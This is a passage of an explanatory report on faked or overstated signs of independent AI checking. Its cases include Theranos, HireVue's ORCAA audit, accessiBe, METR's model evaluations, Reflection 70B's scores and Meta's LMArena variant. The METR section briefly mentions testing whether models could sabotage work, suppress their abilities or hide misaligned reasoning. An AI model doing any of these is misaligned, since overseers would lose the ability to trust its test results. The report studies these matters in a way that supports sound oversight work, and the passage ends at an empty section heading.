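# Fake Signs of Independent Checking in AI: Counterfeit Badges, Audits, Model Cards and Fact-Check Labels, and How to Prevent Them

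## What does a sign of independent checking tell you, and what counts as faking one?

People who buy, use or regulate an AI system can rarely test it themselves, so they rely on signs that someone else has tested it, such as an evaluator's name in a launch announcement, an audit report, a certificate, a model card or a fact-check label. Companies can fake these signs or overstate what real ones show, and an AI system can generate one as easily as any other text. The same problem arose earlier with hallmarks on gold, safety marks on electrical goods and security seals on websites.

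Suppose a hospital manager is choosing between two AI agents that answer patients' billing questions. Both did equally well in demonstrations, and they cost about the same. One vendor's website has a badge reading "independently audited", and the other's has none. The badge helps her only if she can find out who did the audit, what they audited, which criteria they used, when they did it, and what they found. Without those details, she can't tell whether a competent firm spent two months on an audit or the vendor's designer just drew the badge that afternoon.

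### The chain behind a badge

In an *attestation*, a named party states that someone checked a particular thing and reports what the check found. The badge is a *sign of checking*, the part of the attestation that the public sees. The *issuer* does the check and grants the sign. The *subject* is the product, person or organisation being checked. The *relying party* (here the manager, though it could be a regulator or another AI system) acts on the sign without repeating the check.

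A sign of independent checking can refer to four kinds of work. An *evaluation* tests what an AI model does or can do. An *audit* examines an organisation or system against stated criteria and is done by someone independent of it. *Certification* is an issuer's formal confirmation that a product, person or organisation meets a standard, and *accreditation* is a higher body's confirmation that the issuer is competent and impartial. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines both certification and accreditation as attestations by a third party, someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. It calls a company's attestation about itself a "declaration". Work by an outside consultant still counts as the company's own if the company controls the consultant, so a vendor's "review by external experts" may not be independent.

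These checks form a chain. Testers evaluate the billing agent. An auditor compares the results and the vendor's records with the criteria. A certification body decides whether this evidence is sufficient and issues a certificate. A national accreditation body examines the certification body. For example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service has accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) to certify companies' management of AI, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). Global ACI (2026) is at the top of the chain. It has been the single international organisation of accreditation bodies since January 2026, and its members agree to recognise one another's accreditation as equivalent. The bodies higher in the chain vouch for those below them and may never have seen the billing agent.

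Many chains are shorter. Accreditation is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification* (2021) from the IAF, one of the two bodies that merged into Global ACI, so a certifier can issue certificates without being accredited. A lot of AI testing also falls short of an audit. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, did test GPT-4 and Claude, but in 2024 it asked the public not to regard it as having "audited" them. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies and no formal expectation that they would affect a launch. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. The testers never had the final version of GPT-4, according to OpenAI's own system card.

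### The signs now in use for AI

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's evaluation reports up to September 2026 and marks each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR takes no payment for the work, though developers give it access to their models and free use of them.

Fuller audits of AI developers are still rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. It places the best current practice at the lowest of four levels of assurance.

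Certificates are more common. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI, and CEPA, a policy institute, lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the certificate holders. The certificate means that an outside auditor has confirmed the company has a process for identifying and managing AI risks. It doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT answers accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to answering the hospital manager's question because it covers a specific AI agent.

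| Sign | Who issues it | What it concerns | What a reader can confirm from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's statement | The evaluator; developers often repeat it | What one model can do or tends to do | Whether the evaluator publishes the same finding, and for which model |
| Audit report | An audit firm, usually paid by the company | A company or system, against stated criteria | That the firm stands behind the report; the findings only if the company shares them |
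| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A private certification body, never ISO itself | A company's management of AI | Status and scope, by asking the certifier or, for some certificates, searching a global database |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC, with an outside firm auditing controls | One AI agent | A listing in a public registry, if the vendor has one; details of the agent and its tests from the vendor |
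| Model card or system card | The developer | A model or system, its uses, limits and test results | That the developer published it; outside tests only through the tester's own statement |
| Fact-check label | A fact-checking organisation, or a platform showing its verdict | One claim, image or video | Whether the fact-checker's own site carries that verdict on that item |

A model card is a developer's own statement about its model, so unlike a badge, audit or fact-check label, it is a sign of independent checking only where it reports an outsider's work.

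Readers can't always confirm a certificate by looking it up. ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* directs them to IAF CertSearch, a worldwide database of accredited certificates, or to the certifier. But DAkkS, the German accreditation body, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not require certifiers to enter their certificates there. It treats ISO/IEC 42001 data as particularly sensitive and warns that publishing it without the client's consent may breach confidentiality rules. A certificate missing from the database may therefore be fake, valid but kept private by the certifier, or issued by a certifier without accreditation, so a reader who can't find it has to contact the certifier.

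AIUC-1 raises a different problem because one company controls most of the certification process. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to the vendors it certifies. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, writes in *What is AIUC-1* (2026) that AIUC's staff also help the client close gaps before testing begins. The vendor picks the auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC's founders answer that selling insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because certifying a bad agent would cost it money. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much cover AIUC sells and who bears the losses, and the badge doesn't show either.

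A buyer can at least look for the certificate in the STAR Registry, a public list of providers' security credentials. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to the registry in June. The entry for Ada, a maker of customer-service agents, gives the date the company joined and a general paragraph on what AIUC-1 covers (Cloud Security Alliance, *Listings for Ada*, 2025). A buyer who needs to know which version of the agent passed, and when, can ask Ada.

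### Why anyone wants these signs, and what cheap fakes do to them

The standard explanation comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an economics paper about used cars. A car's owner knows whether it is any good but a buyer does not, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average car on offer then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners withdraw.

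His model shows that this can stop trade entirely, even when every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Suppose the quality *x* of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. At a price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values that average car at 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. At a price above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, so buyers still refuse.

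Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains, licences and certification as institutions that repair such markets. Each gives a buyer some reason to believe in quality she cannot see. AI products fit this pattern, and the US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market if it was rigorous and independent enough. Akerlof similarly held that a certifying body does little for the people it certifies unless it is credible.

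An invented example shows what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose 50 vendors sell a sound billing agent and 50 sell a defective one, with one contract each. A sound agent is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its vendor $65,000 to supply. A defective one is worth $20,000 and costs almost nothing to supply. Hospitals can't tell them apart, so they pay the average value of $60,000. That is less than the sound vendors' costs, so those vendors leave the market. An honest audit that costs $10,000 and that only sound agents pass would solve this problem. Hospitals would pay $100,000 for an agent with the audit's badge, and sound vendors could cover their new total cost of $75,000 and stay in the market.

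Then some of the defective vendors copy the badge for nothing. With *f* fakes in circulation, the average agent with a badge is worth

(50 × $100,000 + *f* × $20,000) / (50 + *f*).

With ten fakes that comes to about $86,700, and honest vendors still make money. With 22 it is about $75,600. The 23rd fake lowers it to about $74,800, which is less than an honest vendor needs, so the sound agents leave the market even though more than two thirds of the badges were still true. Besides the harm to the hospitals that fakers cheated, the market loses 50 honest sales, each of which would have created $25,000 of value. Akerlof counted this second loss as part of the cost of dishonesty, writing that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market."

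The collapse happens only if fake badges are cheap to make. A defective agent without a badge can still sell for the $20,000 it is worth, so a fake badge earns its maker only the difference between that and the price of an agent with a badge. The difference is about $60,600 with 16 fakes in circulation and about $59,700 with 17. If each fake cost $60,000 to make, a 17th would lose money, so faking would stop at 16, with the price still about $80,600, and the honest vendors would survive. Prevention can therefore work without making fakes impossible, as long as making one takes enough money or effort, or risks enough punishment, that few vendors with something to hide will bother.

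The hospitals in this example know the share of fakes and adjust exactly, but real people adjust badly. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, had participants decide over repeated rounds whether to hand a task to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about quality, people used AI too little when poor systems were few and too much when they were common. Showing each system's accuracy, though not the quality of its data, helped people avoid the poor ones, enough to offset a doubling in their number. The benefit shrank when poor systems dominated. Nobody in the experiment faced a forged score, so it cannot show how fast people learn to distrust one. But if people rely too much on AI when poor systems are common, even without false reassurance, fakers can probably deceive them for longer than the arithmetic suggests.

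A seal can also lose its meaning without any forgery. In a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites, Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* found that 5.4% of sites with a seal from TRUSTe, a privacy certifier, were untrustworthy according to ratings from a service called SiteAdvisor, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. His *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications* (2009) argues that TRUSTe verified little, so its seal attracted sites that needed help to appear trustworthy. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful site had to change something first. But this reply concerned TRUSTe's privacy standards. A site can meet a privacy standard and still be a bad place to shop, so visitors who took the seal as a general sign of honesty were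 mistaken.

### Six ways a sign can be false

A sign of independent checking implies that the named issuer made it, that it applies to this thing in its present state, and that a real check produced the stated result. The sign is false if any of these claims is untrue.

| Kind of false sign | What is untrue | An AI example | Forged or genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented sign | The issuer does not exist or cannot check anything | A start-up shows a seal from a "safety institute" that consists of one web page | Forged |
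| Impersonation | The real issuer never gave permission | A vendor puts a well-known evaluator's logo on a test the evaluator never ran | Forged |
| Transfer | The check concerned something else | A company certifies its customer-service agent and shows the badge beside its coding agent | Genuine |
| Later alteration | The subject has changed since the check | A vendor swaps the model inside an audited agent and leaves the badge up | Genuine |
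| Overstatement | The check was narrower, weaker or less favourable | An outside test for bioweapons knowledge becomes "independently verified safe" | Genuine |
| Empty issue | The issuer did no check | A certifier signs a template report without opening the product | Genuine |

Only invented signs and impersonation involve forgery. In the other four cases, the issuer exists, granted the sign, and will confirm it if the hospital manager calls. Asking whether a badge is real therefore catches impersonation, and often an invented sign, but misses the other four.

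To catch a sign that was moved from another product, or a product that was altered after it was checked, a buyer has to compare the scope of the attestation with the product on sale. KPMG (2026), for example, announced an AIUC-1 certificate for its agent platform aIQ Capture after more than 900 technical tests. A salesperson who shortened this to "KPMG's AI is certified" would be applying the certificate to all the firm's other AI products. Alteration is a worse problem for AI than for most goods, because developers keep changing what they have already sold. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years with upkeep in between, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

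Readers can detect overstatement only by reading the report itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and reports favourably, after which customers mistake the finding for an endorsement of the whole system. (Her firm sells AI audits, and she was criticising a White House accord that calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies.) If the evaluator did no real checking, even the report may not show it. Accreditation is meant to address this by having someone check the evaluator.

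An honest check that reached the wrong answer belongs to none of the six. Suppose an evaluator attacks the billing agent with hidden instructions, finds none that work, and reports that. Three weeks later a researcher finds one that does. The issuer, the subject, the check and the reported result were all as stated, but the agent was still unsafe. ISO/IEC allows for this by stating that an attestation conveys assurance but does not by itself give a legal guarantee. The proper response is a correction or a *revocation*, the issuer's public withdrawal of its sign. A vendor who keeps the badge up after a revocation is committing impersonation, because it no longer has permission to use the badge.

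The hard case is an honest auditor whose client deceives them. If the vendor supplies a specially prepared version of its agent, or doctored records of the agent's behavior, the auditor reports truthfully on a product that nobody can buy. This is closest to a transfer, with the vendor alone at fault, and an outsider can hardly tell it from a sound audit. Under the scheme Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of the four levels, which is not yet technically feasible.

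## How have companies misused an outside checker's name?

It is often easier to mislead the people who will see an auditor's name than to deceive the auditor. A company can put another organisation's logo on a report that the organisation never approved. It can also call an informal review an audit, quote only the favourable part of a mixed report, or present a tester's access to its product as the tester's approval.

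### Theranos and the drug companies' logos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 to build a machine that could run tests on a drop of blood from a fingertip. In 2008 and 2009 Theranos began working with drug companies on studies of the technology, but the relationships soon deteriorated. Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), the prosecution's account of the case on appeal.

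In April 2010, while courting the pharmacy chain Walgreens, Holmes emailed it three reports that praised the device and carried drug companies' logos. She described them as "three independent due diligence reports" from GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Schering-Plough "after their own technical validation". Theranos had written the reports. Holmes added the logos herself and, shortly before sending the reports, made their conclusions more favourable. Pfizer and Schering-Plough had not validated the device, endorsed the conclusions or agreed to the use of their logos. Walgreens believed that Pfizer had either written or approved the report bearing its name.

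Holmes was still sending the reports to investors in 2014. Daniel Mosley, who invested that October, called "a study report prepared by Pfizer" the most extensive evidence he had received that the technology was reliable. He and another investor, RDV Corporation, testified that the reports were material to their decisions. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), investors found it significant that large, independent companies "were vouching for the technology".

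At her trial in November 2021, Holmes admitted adding the logos without the companies' consent. According to WYSU's *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes takes the witness stand in her fraud trial* (2021), she told the jury, "This work was done in partnership with those companies," and said she had been trying to convey that and wished she had "done it differently". Theranos had done some work with the companies, which probably made the forgery more believable. But her explanation doesn't account for the altered conclusions, or for an email that called Theranos's own reports independent.

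The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients. A separate jury convicted Ramesh Balwani, the company's president. The Ninth Circuit upheld their convictions and an order to repay $452 million. Holmes received 135 months in prison and Balwani 155, according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*. Nobody can say how much the logos contributed to the convictions and sentences, because prosecutors also proved lies about revenue, the military's use of the device and much else.

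A call to the right person at Pfizer would probably have exposed this impersonation, since a Pfizer representative testified that the two companies had no meaningful dealings after 2008. Pfizer itself had little chance to object, because trademark law can help the owner of a misused logo only once the owner finds out, and Holmes sent these reports privately to a few partners and investors.

### HireVue and the ORCAA audit

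HireVue, which sells software for scoring recorded job interviews, had a real audit from a respected auditor. Its customers included Walmart and Goldman Sachs. In 2019 AI researchers called its use of facial analysis "digital snake oil", according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). The company then hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who had written a well-known book on the harm algorithms do.

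On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) said in a press release that the audit had concluded that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." The company also announced that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessments.

In ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), that sentence begins "The assessments", which refers to one product, the ready-made assessments that employers use to hire students and other early-career candidates. These score a candidate's webcam answers and game results on eight competencies, such as adaptability and problem solving. In the case ORCAA examined, the top-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest. ORCAA did not cover the custom assessments HireVue builds for individual clients to predict outcomes such as sales or length of service.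 It wrote that its review "was not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms.

HireVue replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", which made a finding about one product look like a finding about all of them. The brackets at least showed that someone had edited the quotation. In a blog post published the same day in *Industry leadership*, HireVue's chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), quoted more of the sentence but began it "The HireVue assessments", without brackets.

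The audit was also less demanding than the word suggests, and ORCAA itself described it as "an extended conversation". ORCAA's staff interviewed HireVue's teams, a client, a fairness researcher and groups that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. They sorted the concerns they heard on a grid, then worked out with HireVue what to do about the most serious ones. On bias in the scores, ORCAA described the tests that HireVue itself runs. HireVue divides the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest. If 70% of women and 75% of men pass, the ratio is 0.93, above the 0.8 that US hiring guidelines use as a rule of thumb. ORCAA took HireVue's word for which remedies the company had put in place.

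The conversation did turn up problems. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse, and the rate differed between ethnic groups. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue closed the gap by having the algorithm score short answers too. Its study of how regional accents affect scores was unfinished. The press release mentioned none of this, though it did promise that HireVue would keep working with ORCAA to "further enhance" its products.

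Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, objected within weeks. In a Fast Company article that Low (2021) reposted as *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, he accused HireVue of using "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" to suggest that ORCAA had found its assessments broadly free of bias. He wrote that the audit had not examined the products that drew the criticism, including those that used facial analysis. HireVue could quote the report publicly, but Engler had to paraphrase it because the company made him agree not to share it before he could download it.

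Engler added in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA had read documents but had not analysed HireVue's data or tested its models. Under proper standards, he wrote, the work might count only as "a case study or review". However, ORCAA had been the first to call it an audit, and the field had no agreed definition of the word. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing firm, complained in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that plenty of people would "call something an audit", build a nice website and take the money.

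HireVue told The Markup that anyone could get the report and that the press release had specified the scenario ORCAA examined. Both statements are true, though the first leaves out the agreement Engler had to accept. Zuloaga said that HireVue had been open to a wider audit and had put no limits on ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA itself had asked to study a single use. She also said that this use overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take.

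The defence fails on one word. HireVue called the audited case "representative" in both the press release and the blog post, whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because hard cases teach more, which is a sensible way to find problems and a poor way to support a claim about the whole business. (Engler overshot a little in the other direction when he wrote that, by the audit's own account, it "was not representative".)

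ORCAA's view of the announcement isn't public. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment, and the firm's own notice, *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), only referred readers to press coverage and the report. In the report, ORCAA had praised HireVue for volunteering, since most companies never commission an independent audit. Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, said that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field".

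Coming down hard on a company like HireVue has a drawback, because a company that expects a scandal over its press release may decide to keep its problems private. Amazon did this when it found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women. It dropped the tool without telling anyone, and the public learned of it only years later from a reporter. O'Neil said she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem their client couldn't fix, and the client could then no longer plead ignorance. Engler himself granted that the ORCAA audit produced slightly more transparency than a purely private review would have.

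But a better contract would have prevented most of the trouble. Engler contrasts HireVue with Pymetrics, another hiring-software firm, which gave researchers at Northeastern University its data and source code. The researchers examined seven models and did not tell the company in advance what they would look for. They accepted a grant paid before the results were in and kept the right to publish. They did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models, but they could have replied in public if Pymetrics had quoted them selectively.

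### accessiBe and the paid reviews

accessiBe, which makes an AI-powered website plug-in called accessWidget, paid for outside praise and hid the payment, according to US regulators. The company said the plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a set of criteria for making sites usable by people with disabilities. In January 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that this was untrue. Hunton's *AI Company Required to Pay $1 Million for Falsely Touting Capabilities* explains that basic parts of customers' sites, such as menus, headings and tables, still failed to meet the guidelines.

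The FTC also alleged that accessiBe formatted articles and reviews on other websites to look like impartial opinions and concealed its ties to the reviewers. According to Hunton, the company sometimes asked reviewers to leave out or remove the label "sponsored".

AccessiBe settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order in April 2025, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FTC Settles with accessiBe for Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance* (2025). The order required accessiBe to pay $1 million and to stop claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any site compliant. It also bars accessiBe from misrepresenting that an endorser is, in the FTC's words, "an independent organization providing objective information". Each later violation of the order can cost accessiBe up to $51,744.

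That wording would cover a hired evaluator as well as a hired blogger, though the order binds only accessiBe. The alleged offence was hiding the payments. HireVue also paid for its audit, but that was public knowledge. Readers can allow for a payment they know about, but according to the FTC, accessiBe's readers had no way of knowing.

### What evaluators of frontier models put their names to

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, can get genuine outside testing. There appears to be no documented case of anyone forging an evaluator's badge or report for one of these models. The more likely mistake is to treat a narrow test as approval.

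In November 2025, the non-profit tester METR published a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that shows how narrow a careful finding can be. METR estimated the model's "time horizon" at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. This means the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. From this and other evidence, METR judged that, if existing trends held, OpenAI's models were unlikely over the following six months to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend the computers and money they need to run without human help.

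METR did not assess the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend), misuse, help with chemical or biological weapons, or power to persuade. It also left out most of the question of whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, which it had covered for GPT-5 three months earlier. "Evaluated by METR" thus meant something different for two OpenAI models released in the same year. If a sales page had shortened the November finding to "independently assessed as low risk", it would have done what HireVue did with ORCAA's sentence. The wording would be close to METR's own but would omit the two dangers, the six months and the condition about trends.

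Like ORCAA, METR accepted some statements as true without verifying them. OpenAI assured it that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that METR had received every internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances beside the conclusions they supported, so readers can see which conclusions depend on OpenAI's word.

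OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to review and approve the report before METR could publish it, which METR disclosed at the top. When readers asked about the same arrangement for the GPT-5 report, Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of the cuts affected the conclusions or the tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

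Chowdhury was stricter and turned down audits when the company demanded to see the results before publication. METR's compromise can be defended because it gives METR evidence no outsider could otherwise see. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public material for its first Frontier Risk Report, and each company then decided which of that material could appear, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. When METR tests a model without the company's involvement, as it did with several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, it doesn't need permission to publish but has no inside evidence.

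Still, the power to approve a whole report is broader than the power to remove trade secrets. A communications team with this broader power could reject an unflattering sentence, and readers would have only the evaluator's word that it hadn't. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. But an evaluator that needs a company's approval to publish is also in a weak position to correct that company's marketing, unless its contract allows it.

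Developers describe outside testing fairly modestly. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says third-party assessments complement a company's internal ones and may, in appropriate contexts, "help to confirm or build confidence in safety claims". The word "confirm" can mislead, because a tester that assumes a developer's statements are true can't confirm them. Even a test with full access may not measure what a buyer wants to know. Participants at an international meeting on AI testing noted that evaluations do not always measure risk, according to the website of the UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Some only measure how well a model does on public benchmarks.

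The developer's account can also be clearer than the outside checker's. When a reader asked which version of GPT-5 METR had tested, Sato answered that it was GPT-5-thinking and agreed that METR's report should have specified this. He added that OpenAI's system card was clearer about the version.

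## Does a model card describe the model you are using?

A developer's own document is sometimes the best information available, as it was for readers who wanted to know which GPT-5 version METR had tested. But a model card helps a customer only if its results are real, they come from the version the developer released, and the company serving the customer is running that version. Any of these conditions can fail without the card changing.

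### Who writes a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that developers publish a record of one or two pages with every trained model. They took the idea partly from electronics, where manufacturers supply datasheets on how a component performs under different conditions. AI developers supplied little such documentation, so users found the faults after release. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her own face.

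The proposed card lists the model's developer, version and intended use, describes the test data, and breaks the results down by groups such as age and sex. One of the two sample cards covered a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Version 5's results would have misled anyone using version 1, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted an updated card with each release.

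Developers have widely adopted model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found that a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. This gives developers a reason to write cards and to make them flattering.

On a sharing site, whoever controls the account writes the card. If a card includes an outsider's test, the developer still chose to include it, copied the number and described what the test covered. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, and they also recommended outside audits.

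Standardisation hasn't got far since. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that most AI labels and cards still lack explicit versioning. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" if, among other things, an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions. A fragile claim may still be true, but readers have to rely on the developer's word.

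### Reflection 70B's scores

In early September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran a small startup called HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B. He said it was an improved version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. In the model card, *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, he described it as "the world's top open-source LLM" and wrote that he had checked the benchmarks for contamination, meaning test questions that leak into the training data.

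Artificial Analysis, an organisation that tests AI models independently, tested the downloadable files almost immediately. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the downloaded model scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024). Shumer said the files had been damaged during the upload and gave the testers online access to a private version. That version did better, but not as well as he had announced, and Artificial Analysis said it couldn't verify what it was testing. Some users suspected that Anthropic's Claude was producing the answers. Shumer then uploaded new files, which did worse than the private version.

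The original scores came from Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive supplied the training data. About a month after the launch, he published the model files, the data, the code and new results. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) shows the new results beside the old ones.

| Test | What it covers | Announced | Chaudhary's re-run | Change |
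|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the scoring code, which had inflated some results, including those on MATH and GSM8K. He said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, replied that at least four had changed, and the table supports his count.

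A scoring bug could explain the lower numbers, but not why the first downloadable files were so weak or why the private version sometimes referred to itself as Claude. Chaudhary denied having used Claude and said some of the odd answers were reproducible. A sceptic on Reddit pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model to give them. The re-run wasn't independent either, since Chaudhary had produced the first, incorrect figures and Shumer had invested in his company. The public evidence fits careless testing but doesn't rule out deception. Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported", according to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024).

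In the discussion thread *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*, clem, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed deleting the "world's top" claim, the chart of scores and the statement about contamination from the card. Shumer accepted the edit.

Large developers seem to misreport scores less often. Epoch AI, a research group, ran its own GPQA tests on the best available model from each of eight developers and compared the results with published scores, seven from the developers themselves and one from an outside tester. None differed significantly. Six of the seven developers' own scores were higher than Epoch's, but only by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Epoch's margin of error was wide enough that an exaggeration of about four points, or more for some models, could have gone undetected, so the comparison is better evidence against large exaggerations like Reflection's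 than against small ones.

A developer can also raise a score without misreporting it, by training the model on reworded test questions. After the Reflection affair, Nvidia researcher Jim Fan said this was easy enough to set as student homework. He recommended relying on a public ranking in which people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them.

### The Maverick that came second

Visitors to the ranking Fan recommended, now called LMArena, see two anonymous answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo score, as in chess, which rises when its answers win. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

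The LMArena score that Meta announced for Llama 4 came from a version customers couldn't download. Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version", and researchers found a note in Meta's materials that it was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

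The drop of thirty places exaggerates the difference in quality, because neighbouring models often have very close scores. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes. In them, the experimental version wrote longer answers, with more formatting and many emoticons. After a correction for length and formatting, it ranked fifth.

Meta's spokesperson said "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and described this one as a chat version that "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said users were reporting uneven quality because hosting companies were still setting the model up.

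Meta hadn't broken an explicit rule, but LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its policies. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows AI releases closely, told The Verge that the result had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He said the score was "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had received it.

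Meta's use of the score was a transfer, although the company disclosed it to anyone reading closely.

 

A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview excerpted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could get near the top of the ranking, and that the released model had no such tuning. He meant this as a criticism of the ranking. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said as he was leaving the company that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, in an interview covered by The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

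Meta also had many chances at a good score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the main ranking shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 43 including those on the image ranking. LMArena let developers test models privately without publishing every result. A developer who publishes only the best of many results benefits from luck. If 27 equally good models each had a random error of about 10 points in their scores, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

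### Copied cards on model-sharing sites

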